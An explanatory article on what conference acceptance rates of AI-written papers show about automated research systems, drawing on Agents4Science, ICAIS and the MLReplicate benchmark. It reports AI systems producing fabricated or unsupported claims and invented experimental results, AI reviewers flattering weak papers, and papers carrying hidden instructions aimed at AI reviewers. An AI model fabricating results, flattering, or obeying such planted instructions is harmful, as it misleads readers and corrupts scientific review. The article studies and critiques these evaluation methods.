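# Acceptance rates as a benchmark for automated research systems: what the fraction of accepted papers can and cannot show

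## What does it mean for a paper to be accepted at an automated conference?

An automated research system is software that takes a topic and produces a complete research paper, usually running experiments along the way. It uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two early examples are the AI Scientist (2024) and Agent Laboratory (2025). Much of the activity is in machine learning, where software can run the experiments because they need only code, data and computing time.

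Developers of these systems have to show that the papers have scientific worth, but close reading by experts is slow and expensive. Many therefore use the same test that human researchers face, acceptance by a conference. In computer science, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. Authors submit full papers, reviewers score them and the organisers accept some. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted papers divided by the number of papers counted.

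Since 2025 a few conferences have also used AI for much of the reviewing. An automated reviewer is a language model or an agent (a language model that can use tools such as web search) that reads a paper and returns scores, comments and sometimes an accept or reject decision. An automated conference is a venue, or a copy of a venue's review process, in which automated reviewers do most or all of the judging.

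### From a prompt to a decision

A paper begins when a person gives the system a topic in a prompt, which can be very short. In *MLReplicate*, a benchmark of six such systems, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave one system only a goal (reforming peer review at AI conferences) and a question (how two-way feedback and rewards could make reviewers more accountable).

From there the system typically searches the literature, settles on an idea and drafts a plan. A coding component turns the plan into a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the component tries to fix it using the error message, up to a set number of times. This stage produces code, logs and result files. A writing component then drafts the text, adds figures and references, and produces a PDF. Some systems skip the experiments and generate only the text. People may also fix citations or formatting at the end,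 so even a "fully automated" paper can have had some human help before review.

The venue first checks that the submission is complete. The organisers reject incomplete papers without review (a desk rejection) and send the rest to the automated reviewers. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference reviewer used by AiraXiv, an open-access publishing platform for human and AI authors. The reviewer converts the PDF into machine-readable text and extracts the main contributions and methods. It then runs five literature searches, gathers up to 20 candidate papers, discards those with a relevance score below 0.5 and keeps at most ten. It summarises the five most relevant in detail and uses only the abstracts of the others. A language model (Google's Gemini 3 Pro by default) then uses this material to write a review and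 score the paper on seven dimensions, including originality, soundness, clarity and how well the evidence supports the claims.

That procedure is a manuscript-only review, which does not use the code, data or logs from the experimental stage. A reviewer can catch a contradiction between the abstract and a table, but cannot check whether the numbers in the table came from a real run. The alternative, artifact-aware review, also examines the code, logs and output files.

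Next the venue combines the scores. Suppose it requires an average of at least 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 6, and three reviewers give a paper 5, 4 and 3. The average is 4.0, so the paper passes. If the last reviewer had given a 2 instead, the average would have been 3.67 and the paper would have failed.

The requirement of 4.0 is an example of an acceptance bar, the score or rule that turns reviews into a decision. A conference can use a fixed bar and accept every paper above a set score, or use a quota and accept a set share of the submissions, however good they are overall. If the submissions improve from one year to the next, the acceptance rate rises under a fixed bar but stays the same under a quota, and some papers that would have been accepted the year before are rejected.

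Physical space can limit acceptances almost as a quota would. NeurIPS (2026), a large annual machine learning conference, accepted 102 workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting. The acceptance rate was 21.5% for Sydney, 25.4% for Paris and 23.6% for Atlanta. The organisers attributed the differences to the number of submissions and the number of rooms at each site, and wrote that they would have liked to accept many more proposals. A proposal for Paris therefore had somewhat better odds than one for Sydney, for reasons unrelated to its content.

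### Agents4Science 2025

Organisers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (Agents4Science) online on 22 October 2025. Its home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025), presents it as the first venue to require AI authorship. The rules required the AI to contribute as a sole first author would, doing the coding, figures and writing, while people could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. Authors could use any model. Papers had one round of review, and authors could not reply or revise.

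*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that the conference received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each reviewed the remaining 253 under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines and scored them from 1 to 6. The organisers had already adjusted the models' shared instructions to bring their scores closer to those human reviewers had given past papers from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The three models still differed a good deal in how generously they scored.

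Seventy-nine papers averaged 4.0 or more and went on to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both sets of reviews and accepted 48.

The fixed threshold of 4.0 therefore determined which papers reached a human reader. The automated reviewers could reject a paper on their own, as they did with 174 that no expert assessed, but they could not accept one. Of the 79 papers they passed, 31 failed at the next stage. The conference's published rules had described a smaller role for the experts, choosing talks and awards from among the top-rated papers. Anyone who read only those rules would have thought acceptance was more automated than it was.

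One of the 48 was *Simulating Two-Sided Job Marketplaces with AI Agents*, which used language models as economic agents to study the tradeoff between efficiency and equity in a job market. Its authors reported that AI had done most of the work at every stage. The expert reviewer, an economics professor, called it "a really interesting paper" and thought the results were well supported.

The organisers also ran automated checks separate from the scoring. They searched for every cited reference and found no sign of fabrication in about 44% of the submissions, but at least one suspect reference in each of the others. They also scanned for hidden instructions aimed at the AI reviewers and flagged two papers, neither of which was accepted. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page also has a column for an AI agent's audit of the submitted code, although Bianchi and colleagues say the final decisions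 combined the AI and human reviews.

Most of the 48 accepted papers seem to have come from people and models working together, so the 48 should not be read as successes of automated research systems in the strict sense. Authors had to disclose how much of the work AI had done at four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing. They put the AI share at 95% or more at all four stages in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers, or about seven. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers, or eight, came from specialised research agents, and most authors had worked with general-purpose commercial models. The AI shares are the authors' own estimates, and the counts are small.

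### ICAIS 2025

The 1st International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS 2025) followed a month later, in Beijing on 23–25 November. The organisers included the University of Chicago, Zhongguancun Academy, Tsinghua University and Westlake University, according to UChicago CS News' *UChicago researchers help launch first International Conference on AI Scientists in Beijing* (2025). AiraXiv handled the submissions. Unlike Agents4Science, ICAIS also took human-written papers, in a separate track, so the figures for the two tracks can be compared.

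Pan and colleagues count 114 final submissions. Three automated reviewers assessed each one. Two were single models that produce a review directly, and the third was an agent. A human expert then made the final decision. The conference accepted 42 papers: 26 of the 82 AI-generated ones (31.7%) and 16 of the 32 human-written ones (50.0%).

Pan and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the platform filtered for quality. That assumes the AI-generated papers were weaker, which we can't tell from the acceptance rates alone. The samples are also small. If both tracks had the same underlying chance of acceptance, a gap at least this wide would turn up about 7% of the time, by a standard test of two proportions.

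The experts' decisions agreed fairly well with the AI scores. When one accepted and one rejected paper were compared at random, the accepted paper had the higher AI score about 78% of the time. The automated reviewers and the experts may have recognised the same qualities. If the experts saw the AI reviews before deciding, the reviews may also have influenced them.

Authors at ICAIS could revise their papers after receiving the AI reviews, which came back in about ten hours on average. During the short conference window, 19.3% of submissions had at least one new version, and the later versions generally scored higher. Pan and colleagues see this as evidence that the feedback helped, and it may well have. But some authors could also adjust their papers to the automated reviewers before the final decision, which nobody at Agents4Science could do.

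People made the final decisions at both venues, and a more recent conference has kept this arrangement. CAISc's *Call For Papers* (2026), for an online meeting in July 2026, assigned open-ended papers to a panel of AI reviewers and left the final evaluation to experts in the field.

Some benchmarks instead borrow a conference's review software. Gaddipati and colleagues ran their systems' papers through the ICAIS platform and reported which ones the automated pipeline accepted. Human reviewers then saw only the accepted papers. "Accepted at ICAIS" can therefore mean that an expert approved a paper for the conference or that only software has passed it.

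### Several rates from one venue

Even a single conference with published counts has more than one possible acceptance rate. The table below lists the possible rates, calculated from the figures that Bianchi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues report.

| Venue | Papers counted | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science 2025 | 315 submissions | 48 accepted | 15% |
| Agents4Science 2025 | 253 complete submissions | 48 accepted | 19% |
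| Agents4Science 2025 | 253 complete submissions | 79 passed the automated reviewers | 31% |
| Agents4Science 2025 | 79 papers that reached a human expert | 48 accepted | 61% |
| ICAIS 2025 | 114 final submissions | 42 accepted | 37% |
| ICAIS 2025 | 82 AI-generated submissions | 26 accepted | 32% |
| ICAIS 2025 | 32 human-written submissions | 16 accepted | 50% |

All of these are correct, and they answer different questions. The 15% is the success rate of everything that authors sent in. The 19% leaves out the incomplete submissions, which is reasonable for judging how strict the reviewers were but flattering to any system that often fails to finish a paper. (Press coverage adds a small discrepancy of its own: Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) puts the total at 314.)

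Agents4Science would have accepted 31% of submissions if it had stopped at its automated reviewers. This is the closer comparison for a benchmark with no human stage. Comparing such a benchmark's result with the 19% would make its papers look better than they are, because the Agents4Science papers also had to pass human review.

Comparing the two conferences is also unreliable. ICAIS accepted 32% of AI-generated papers, well above the 19% at Agents4Science, but the venues had different authors, reviewer models and rules on revision, and the rates alone are not enough to tell how much each of these contributed to the gap. Both sets of figures date from autumn 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones that wrote and reviewed those papers.

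### From accepted papers to research ability

Developers care about acceptance because of what they hope it implies. Cowan, speaking for the developer of a system named Carl, which had a paper accepted at a workshop of ICLR 2025, told R&D World that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building", just as it does for human scientists. Research teams announce acceptances in the same spirit, as Zhang (2025) did for a team with six papers at ICAIS. Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

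1. A conference accepted the system's papers.
2. So the papers are good.
3. So the system can do research.

How much we can learn from an automated conference accepting papers depends on which model reviewed them, how high the acceptance threshold was, and which papers were counted. Gaddipati and colleagues gave several systems the same topics and the same reviewers, which removes some of that uncertainty but not all of it.

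We can infer that an accepted paper is good only if acceptance tracks quality. Automated reviewers are modeled on human decisions, so the reliability of human reviewing matters. It matters even more whether an accepted paper reports sound research, with experiments that took place and results that support the claims.

The last step is to infer a lasting ability from a handful of papers. A human scientist with several good papers has usually shown skills that carry over to the next project, but this may not be true of software, because a success may owe as much to the topic, or to a lucky run, as to the system. One way to test this is to check whether different systems succeed on the same topics. The stronger claim that one system does research better than another needs a fair comparison, in which the systems face the same topics, reviewers and rules for counting failures.

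## What happened when six systems were given the same eight topics?

Gaddipati and colleagues released MLReplicate in May 2026 because nobody had systematically compared automated research systems under the same conditions. They turned eight award-winning papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) into specifications, each with the paper's hypotheses, experimental design and evaluation criteria. They then ran six systems on all eight topics and sent the resulting papers to the ICAIS review platform, and experts read only the ones that passed.

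Six of the eight source papers report research. Their subjects include how chatbots can take a more active part in long conversations, the order in which some language models fill in missing words, and how much prediction helps a government find the people who are worst off. The other two are position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. One calls for AI conferences to reform peer review, and the other calls for AI safety research to prioritize the future of work. A system built to run experiments has to devise some for these two topics.

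The six systems were Agent Laboratory, AI Researcher, CycleResearcher, Tiny Scientist and two versions of the AI Scientist. All have public code. Gaddipati and colleagues left out closed systems such as Zochi, which they could not run themselves, and systems that handle only one stage of research.

The language models behind the six systems date from 2024 and early 2025. Agent Laboratory ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, while AI Researcher and Tiny Scientist ran on the older GPT-4o. Both versions of the AI Scientist support a May 2024 release of GPT-4o, and the first also supports Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CycleResearcher uses models that its developers trained to write papers. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so MLReplicate's scores are weak evidence of what such systems can do today.

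### From 48 planned papers to ten accepted

Six systems and eight topics should have produced 48 papers, but three runs failed, which left 45. Eight of those fell below the minimum page count, so they were not reviewed. The platform reviewed the other 37 and accepted ten.

Those ten papers are 27% of the reviewed papers, 22% of the finished ones and 21% of the planned ones. Gaddipati and colleagues lead with the 27%, but only the 21% counts both the crashed runs and the short papers as failures.

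In one logged run, Tiny Scientist's planning component proposed an image-recognition network for a text-only collection of Yelp reviews, and the program crashed as soon as it tried to build the model. In another, the coding component wrote valid code for a model that expected text, images and audio. The data again contained only text, and the coding component used its remaining attempts trying to fix an error that came from the plan. Tiny Scientist succeeded every time on simple text classification. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that planning held these systems back more than coding did.

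Agent Laboratory received five of the ten acceptances and AI Researcher received one. CycleResearcher and Tiny Scientist received the other four between them, with at least one each. Neither version of the AI Scientist received any. The table lists these counts, along with the cost and running time per paper for every system except AI Scientist v2.

| System | Cost per paper | Running time | Papers accepted (of 8 topics) |
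|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | $0.92 | 18 minutes | 5 |
| CycleResearcher | $0.46 | 4 minutes | 1 to 3 |
| Tiny Scientist | $1.09 | 46 minutes | 1 to 3 |
| AI Researcher | $17.72 | 38 minutes | 1 |
| AI Scientist v1 | about $15 | 8 hours | 0 |

From figures like these Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that spending more does not predict better papers. Their main example is that the cheapest system did better with human reviewers than the most expensive one. (Their abstract describes the gap between the two as 38-fold in input tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. That number matches the costs. In input tokens the gap is about 840-fold, from 8,100 to 6.8 million.)

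The example is weaker than it looks. CycleResearcher is cheap partly because it only generates text, without searching the literature or running experiments. AI Researcher's human score depends on its single accepted paper. The systems also used different models, and nobody ran the same system on a small and a large budget. The figures do show that an expensive system can perform badly, but MLReplicate did not test whether any of the six would have written better papers with more computing time.

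### Unequal starting points

Agent Laboratory's five acceptances look like a clear lead. But each system expects its input in its own format, and some of the formats held much more information than others:

- Tiny Scientist received two sentences, a research goal and a question, which GPT-4o had written from the abstract of the source paper.
- AI Scientist v2 received the title, keywords, a one-line summary and the abstract.
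- AI Researcher received the title and a ranked list of earlier papers that the source had built on, with notes on how it had used them.
- CycleResearcher received a short text and a list of relevant references from the source paper.
- Agent Laboratory received notes on every stage of the project, from planning to writing the report. GPT-5 wrote these notes with the source paper in front of it.

GPT-5 is a much stronger model than o3-mini, and it had access to a finished, award-winning study. We can't tell from these results whether Agent Laboratory won because it is the better system or because it had the best instructions. The example configuration that Gaddipati and colleagues published also turns on Agent Laboratory's "copilot mode", which lets a person give feedback along the way.

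The inputs also affected how closely the systems stayed on topic. Gaddipati and colleagues measured how similar each paper's vocabulary was to that of its source, on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1. AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.42, Agent Laboratory and Tiny Scientist 0.31, CycleResearcher 0.25 and AI Researcher only 0.05. So AI Researcher hardly wrote about the topics it was given. AI Scientist v2 stayed closest to the sources but still had nothing accepted.

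People also repaired some of the manuscripts before submission, and the amount of repair differed between systems. A system whose papers needed a lot of repair could therefore look more capable than it was.

CycleResearcher runs no experiments, so any experimental results in its papers are generated text. At least one of those papers was accepted anyway. Acceptance in MLReplicate therefore can't be evidence that any system ran an experiment.

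### Three reviews and a decision

Gaddipati and colleagues attribute the ten acceptances to automated review. But at ICAIS itself, a human expert made the final decision, and there are signs that this also happened with these ten.

The platform's three AI reviews came from DeepReviewer, SafeReviewer and an agent that the platform labels ZGCA. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained DeepReviewer on research papers together with structured review steps and final assessments. SafeReviewer is designed to resist hidden instructions in the papers it reads. Zhu and Weng worked on DeepReviewer, SafeReviewer and CycleResearcher, one of the six systems under test. Shared methods could have biased the reviews towards CycleResearcher's papers, though its one to three acceptances do not suggest a large advantage.

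Pan and colleagues, who built the platform, describe the AI reviews as advice and give no formula for combining three reviews into a decision.

Ten of the 20 papers on AiraXiv's *π Spotlight* page are probably MLReplicate's ten accepted papers, although the page does not name the systems behind them. Gaddipati and colleagues link to the ICAIS papers with "spotlight" status in a footnote. Nine of the listed papers have titles that closely match the eight ICML topics. A tenth, on personalised recommendations, matches none of the topics but would fit AI Researcher, because its title mentions a "causal-informed" method and human reviewers in MLReplicate criticised AI Researcher for describing a causal-inference module that was missing from the implementation.

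If so, they went through the real conference. The manuscript of *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature for Risk Control* (2025), one of the nine, is marked in its header as under review at ICAIS 2025. On the platform, its "Accept" appears under the heading "Meta Review & Human Decision", but the space for the meta-review, where an expert would normally explain the decision, is blank. The platform may show this heading no matter who decides, but given how Pan and colleagues describe the process, a person probably made the choice.

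The three AI reviewers gave *A Pilot Study Evaluating Large Language Models as Reviewers at Academic Conferences* (2025) ratings of 4.0, 3 and 2.5, an average of about 3.2. Pan and colleagues report that the median AI score at ICAIS was above 4.5 for accepted papers and about 3.0 for rejected ones. The pilot study was therefore accepted with a score typical of a rejected paper. Any cut-off low enough to admit it would also have admitted many papers that ICAIS rejected.

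The paper was accepted even though the AI reviewers had noticed serious problems, all of which are listed in the agent's review. The paper proposes a system in which a language model rates submissions without being given their full text. It describes a result with a p-value of 0.495 as "marginally significantly lower", although researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference significant. Its main evidence of better reviews is a survey of nine people.

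*Quantifying the Trade-offs in Policy Evaluation* (2025), another of the nine, has an error that a reader can check by hand. The paper looks at a programme that screens a share α of the population in order to find the worst-off share β. It defines the programme's value V as the fraction of the worst-off people whom the screening reaches:

V = P(screened and worst off) / β

If the predictions carry no information, being screened and being worst off are independent, so the probability of both is α × β and V equals α. For example, a programme that screens a random fifth of the population should reach about a fifth of the worst-off people. The paper instead reports a value of zero. The agent also caught this contradiction, and DeepReviewer rated the paper only 2.5. In both cases an automated reviewer found the fault, but the decision went against its assessment.

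The reviewers were less reliable on originality. The agent praised *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature for Risk Control* as a "conceptually novel unification", and DeepReviewer also called its framework novel. But the central idea was already in the ICML paper the system was working from, *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*. MLReplicate is presented as a reproducibility benchmark, but its reviewers judged each paper as if it were new research, so a system could earn credit for originality by restating its source.

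If MLReplicate's papers were ICAIS submissions, they made up ten of the 26 AI-generated papers the conference accepted and perhaps 37 of the 82 it received. MLReplicate's 27% acceptance rate and the conference's 32% would then be based partly on the same papers, so neither could independently support the other.

### What the experts found

Three experts reviewed each of the ten accepted papers, knowing that AI had written them. On a form that followed the NeurIPS template, they rated qualities such as significance, originality and clarity from 1 to 4 and reported whether they had noticed any hallucinations, meaning invented content.

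Most overall scores were on the reject side. Agent Laboratory did best, with an average of 3.2 and one "strong accept". If the form used the 2025 NeurIPS scale, which runs from 1 to 6, that average is close to a borderline reject. Gaddipati and colleagues report that none of the systems produced papers that the experts considered reliably ready for publication.

The complaints differed from system to system. Agent Laboratory tested its methods only on synthetic data but made broad claims about them. Tiny Scientist used datasets that did not suit the task and measured novelty with a poorly defined metric. CycleResearcher's papers made contradictory claims about how much faster a method was and referred to content that did not exist. AI Researcher's paper had passed conference review with template placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" and "[Metric 1]" in place of experimental details, a fault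 that takes no expertise to spot.

The experts knew that AI wrote the papers, which may have made them look harder for invented content or score more harshly. MLReplicate included no human-written papers for comparison, so the effect can't be measured. But many of the faults the experts reported, such as placeholders and contradictory numbers, are visible to any reader.

Gaddipati and colleagues' best-known figure is that 59% of the accepted work contained fabricated or unsupported claims. They describe it in some places as a share of the accepted papers and in others as a share of the expert evaluations. It can't be a share of ten papers, because five would be 50% and six would be 60%. A share of the evaluations fits better, though not perfectly. Three reviews of each paper should give 30 evaluations, of which 17 would be 57% and 18 would be 60%. If one evaluation was missing or left the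 question blank, 17 out of 29 would give 59%.

Each paper could receive at most three flags, so the seventeen flags must involve at least six of the ten accepted papers and could involve all ten. In each flagged paper, at least one expert judged a claim to be fabricated or unsupported. This is a serious result, but it does not mean that 59% of the papers were fabricated. The experts also did not rerun the experiments, so they could have missed invented results that looked plausible.

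### Agreement between the AI and human scores

Gaddipati and colleagues also measured the correlation between the experts' scores and the AI ratings of the same ten papers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations for soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84) were statistically significant, but those for the overall rating (0.29) and clarity were too weak to distinguish from chance.

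These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only ten papers. By a standard calculation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.29, and from about 0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.77. The ranges overlap a good deal, so it is too early to say that AI reviewers judge soundness well but overall quality badly, though the results lean that way.

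The ten papers are also an unusual sample, because all of them had been accepted. An entrance exam will usually look less useful for predicting later grades than it is if only the students who passed are counted, because their exam scores tend to be close together. The same can happen with AI ratings. Across all the ICAIS submissions, including the rejected papers, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the AI scores and the human decisions. However, that is a different comparison, and the experts may have seen the AI reviews.

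Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review is suitable for coarse filtering but cannot replace expert judgment. The claim that it cannot replace experts has good support, since experts found serious faults in papers that had passed. The claim about coarse filtering needs evidence about the papers that were filtered out, but no expert in MLReplicate read any of the 27 that were reviewed and rejected. Some of them may have been better than the ten that passed. This matters most for the two versions of the AI Scientist, whose papers never reached the expert stage, so there is no human assessment to check their score of zero against.

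## How much does the rate depend on which model does the reviewing?

The three models that reviewed for Agents4Science used the same prompt but gave very different scores. GPT-5 averaged 2.30 out of 6, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.23, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Only Gemini's average was above the conference's bar of 4.0.

Bianchi and colleagues do not give the number of papers that each model would have passed alone, but Gemini's average score of 4.23 implies a minimum. If scores are whole numbers, a paper below the bar gets at most a 3 and a paper above it at most a 6. Gemini alone would then have passed at least 41% of the papers, since (4.23 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.41. That is more than 100 papers, compared with the 79 that passed on the average of all three models. The real number is probably a good deal higher, because the minimum assumes that Gemini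 gave every paper either a 3 or a 6.

GPT-5 could have passed only the papers to which it gave its highest score. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an outside analysis of the conference's public reviews, found that the harshest reviewer never gave a score above 4. The analysis identifies the reviewers only by number, but their averages match those of the three models, and the harshest corresponds to GPT-5. On 49% of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. One paper got a 1 from GPT-5 and a 6 from Gemini. The models reported a confidence of 5 out of 5 in all 751 AI reviews, so their confidence was no help in choosing between them.

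On the 79 papers that also had a human score, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Bianchi and colleagues also found flattery in the AI reviews, especially Gemini's. Gemini described one submission as "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected unfinished experiments or cherry-picked results.

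The 79 papers are not a random sample, though. A paper that Gemini overrated was more likely to reach the experts, and a paper that GPT-5 underrated was more likely to drop out before they saw it. The comparison therefore makes Gemini look somewhat worse, and GPT-5 somewhat better, than a random sample would.

Averaging the three models' scores did not give them equal influence either. The outside analysis found about 90% agreement between the ranking by average score and the ranking by Gemini's scores alone. The wider spread of Gemini's scores explains this better than their higher level, which is the explanation the analysis gives. Adding two points to every score from one reviewer would not change the order of the averages, but a reviewer whose scores run from 1 to 6 moves the average more than one whose scores run from 1 to 4. Gemini's high scores did lift more papers over the fixed bar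 of 4.0.

### Harsher scales and different rankings

Two reviewers can disagree because one uses a harsher scale or because they rank the papers differently. Suppose three reviewers score the same five papers, and a paper needs a 4 to pass:

| Paper | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 20% | 60% |

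Reviewer B is exactly one point harsher than Reviewer A. Recalibrating B, either by adding a point to each of its scores or by lowering its bar to 3, makes the two reviewers accept the same three papers.

Reviewer C has the same average and acceptance rate as Reviewer A, but they agree on only one accepted paper. Adjusting C's scale cannot fix this, because C prefers different papers. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would think that A and C agreed with each other and that B disagreed with both.

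The models reviewing for Agents4Science differed both in how high they scored papers and in how they ranked them. Recalibration could have closed the gap of almost two points between the GPT-5 and Gemini averages. But it would not have raised the correlation between pairs of models, which averaged only 0.48, because shifting or stretching a model's scale does not change a correlation. If two reviewers with a correlation of 0.48 each accepted their top 31% of papers, and their scores followed a bell curve, they would share only about half of their acceptances. Two venues could therefore report the same acceptance rate for a system while accepting largely different papers.

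Models whose scores correlate weakly can still notice the same faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. If this also holds for machine learning papers, AI reviewers often see the same faults but differ on how much they matter. Three models on a panel would then be more likely than three people to miss the same faults.

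### Predicting human decisions

Researchers usually test an automated reviewer by checking whether it can predict a conference's decisions. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested the AI Scientist's own reviewer on past ICLR papers. The reviewer generates five reviews and then makes a decision in the role of an area chair, the person who oversees the reviewers at a conference.

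Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For comparison, they used figures from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two groups of people judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it would accept | Rejected papers it would accept | Balanced accuracy |
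|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |

The model behind the reviewer could have seen the older decisions during training, but not those from 2025. The drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably did not help much.

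Yamada and colleagues conclude that their automated reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it makes the opposite mistakes. The human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that another group of reviewers had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

Two reviewers with the same balanced accuracy but different error rates can produce acceptance rates that differ by a factor of two. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers in the test. The automated reviewer's error rates imply that it accepted about 66% of them, while a reviewer with the human error rates would have accepted about 31%.

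An earlier version of the same reviewer was much harsher. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the AI Scientist on a May 2024 release of GPT-4o and gave its reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which had been successful at their venues. The reviewer rejected nine and accepted only one, which people had rejected. It also rejected all seven papers the AI Scientist wrote for the study. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a reviewer's name tells readers little about how it will judge papers unless its version and underlying model are also given.

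The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that several research teams use to score AI-written papers, also has trouble with papers near the borderline. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. The tool gave the accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The original human reviewers gave them averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52.

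That comparison puts the Stanford reviewer at a disadvantage, because the human scores helped determine which papers ICLR accepted and because the tool uses a narrower range of scores. A fairer measure is the AUC, the probability that a random accepted paper has a higher score than a random rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report averages and spreads that imply an AUC of about 0.60 for the Stanford reviewer, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

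The tool gives no accept or reject decision, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and judged which way it leaned. They judged the reviews favourable for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62%. A favourable review from this tool therefore puts an AI-written paper level with about half of ICLR's rejected papers, which also received one.

The AI scores at ICAIS had an AUC of 0.78, which looks much better, but the AI reviews may have influenced the experts' decisions. Submissions to a new conference may also have varied more in quality than those to ICLR, which would make the good papers easier to tell from the weak ones.

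Newer models can do better, though the result depends on what they have to produce. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares ratings with percentiles, which place a paper relative to others, on a set of ICLR 2026 papers:

| Model | AUC from ratings | AUC from percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The ratings from the two OpenAI models were no better than chance at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, but their percentiles were clearly better. An AUC depends only on the order of the papers, so the percentiles must contain information that the ratings lack. One likely reason is that a coarse rating scale gives many papers the same score.

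Gemini 4 Argon's 0.92 is far above any older result. ICLR's 2026 decisions were public before this model came out, so some of them may have been in its training data. The ICLR 2027 submissions are a cleaner test because the conference had not yet decided on them. On 99 of these papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's scores. On another set of 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for a single person.

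Earlier automated reviewers agreed with a human reviewer about as well as a second human did. Jiang and Ng, who built the Stanford reviewer, reported a correlation of 0.42 between their tool and one human reviewer on ICLR 2025 papers, and 0.41 between two human reviewers. The best models of late 2026 agree with human reviewers better than human reviewers agree with each other. Most published acceptance rates for automated research systems come from reviewers older than these models.

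### Leniency and AI-written papers

If automated reviewers prefer AI-written papers, an automated research system will have a higher acceptance rate than its work deserves. The strongest evidence of such a preference comes from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*. They extracted keywords from 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a paper on each set. An AI reviewer running on DeepSeek-R1 then scored all 200 papers and accepted those with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

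It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were only 0.28 points apart (6.21 and 5.94), but so many papers were close to the acceptance threshold that this difference produced a 29-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers.

They then showed people the 15 pairs in which the reviewer had most strongly preferred the AI-written paper. People chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of the comparisons and the AI-written one in 33.3%. With so few pairs, we can't be confident that people really preferred the human-written papers. But if the AI reviewer had been right, people should have favored the AI-written papers most clearly in these pairs.

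Another possible explanation for the 78% is that the AI reviewer was rewarding good-looking results as well as the writing style. To save time, the system that wrote the papers predicted its experimental results instead of running any experiments. Invented results can be arbitrarily clean, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot check them.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues had a language model polish the wording of human-written papers without changing the content. The more of the text it polished, the higher the scores. Among papers that had averaged 5.69, polishing 40% of the text raised the average to 5.94, an increase almost as large as the original gap between AI-written and human-written papers. This suggests that style alone can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

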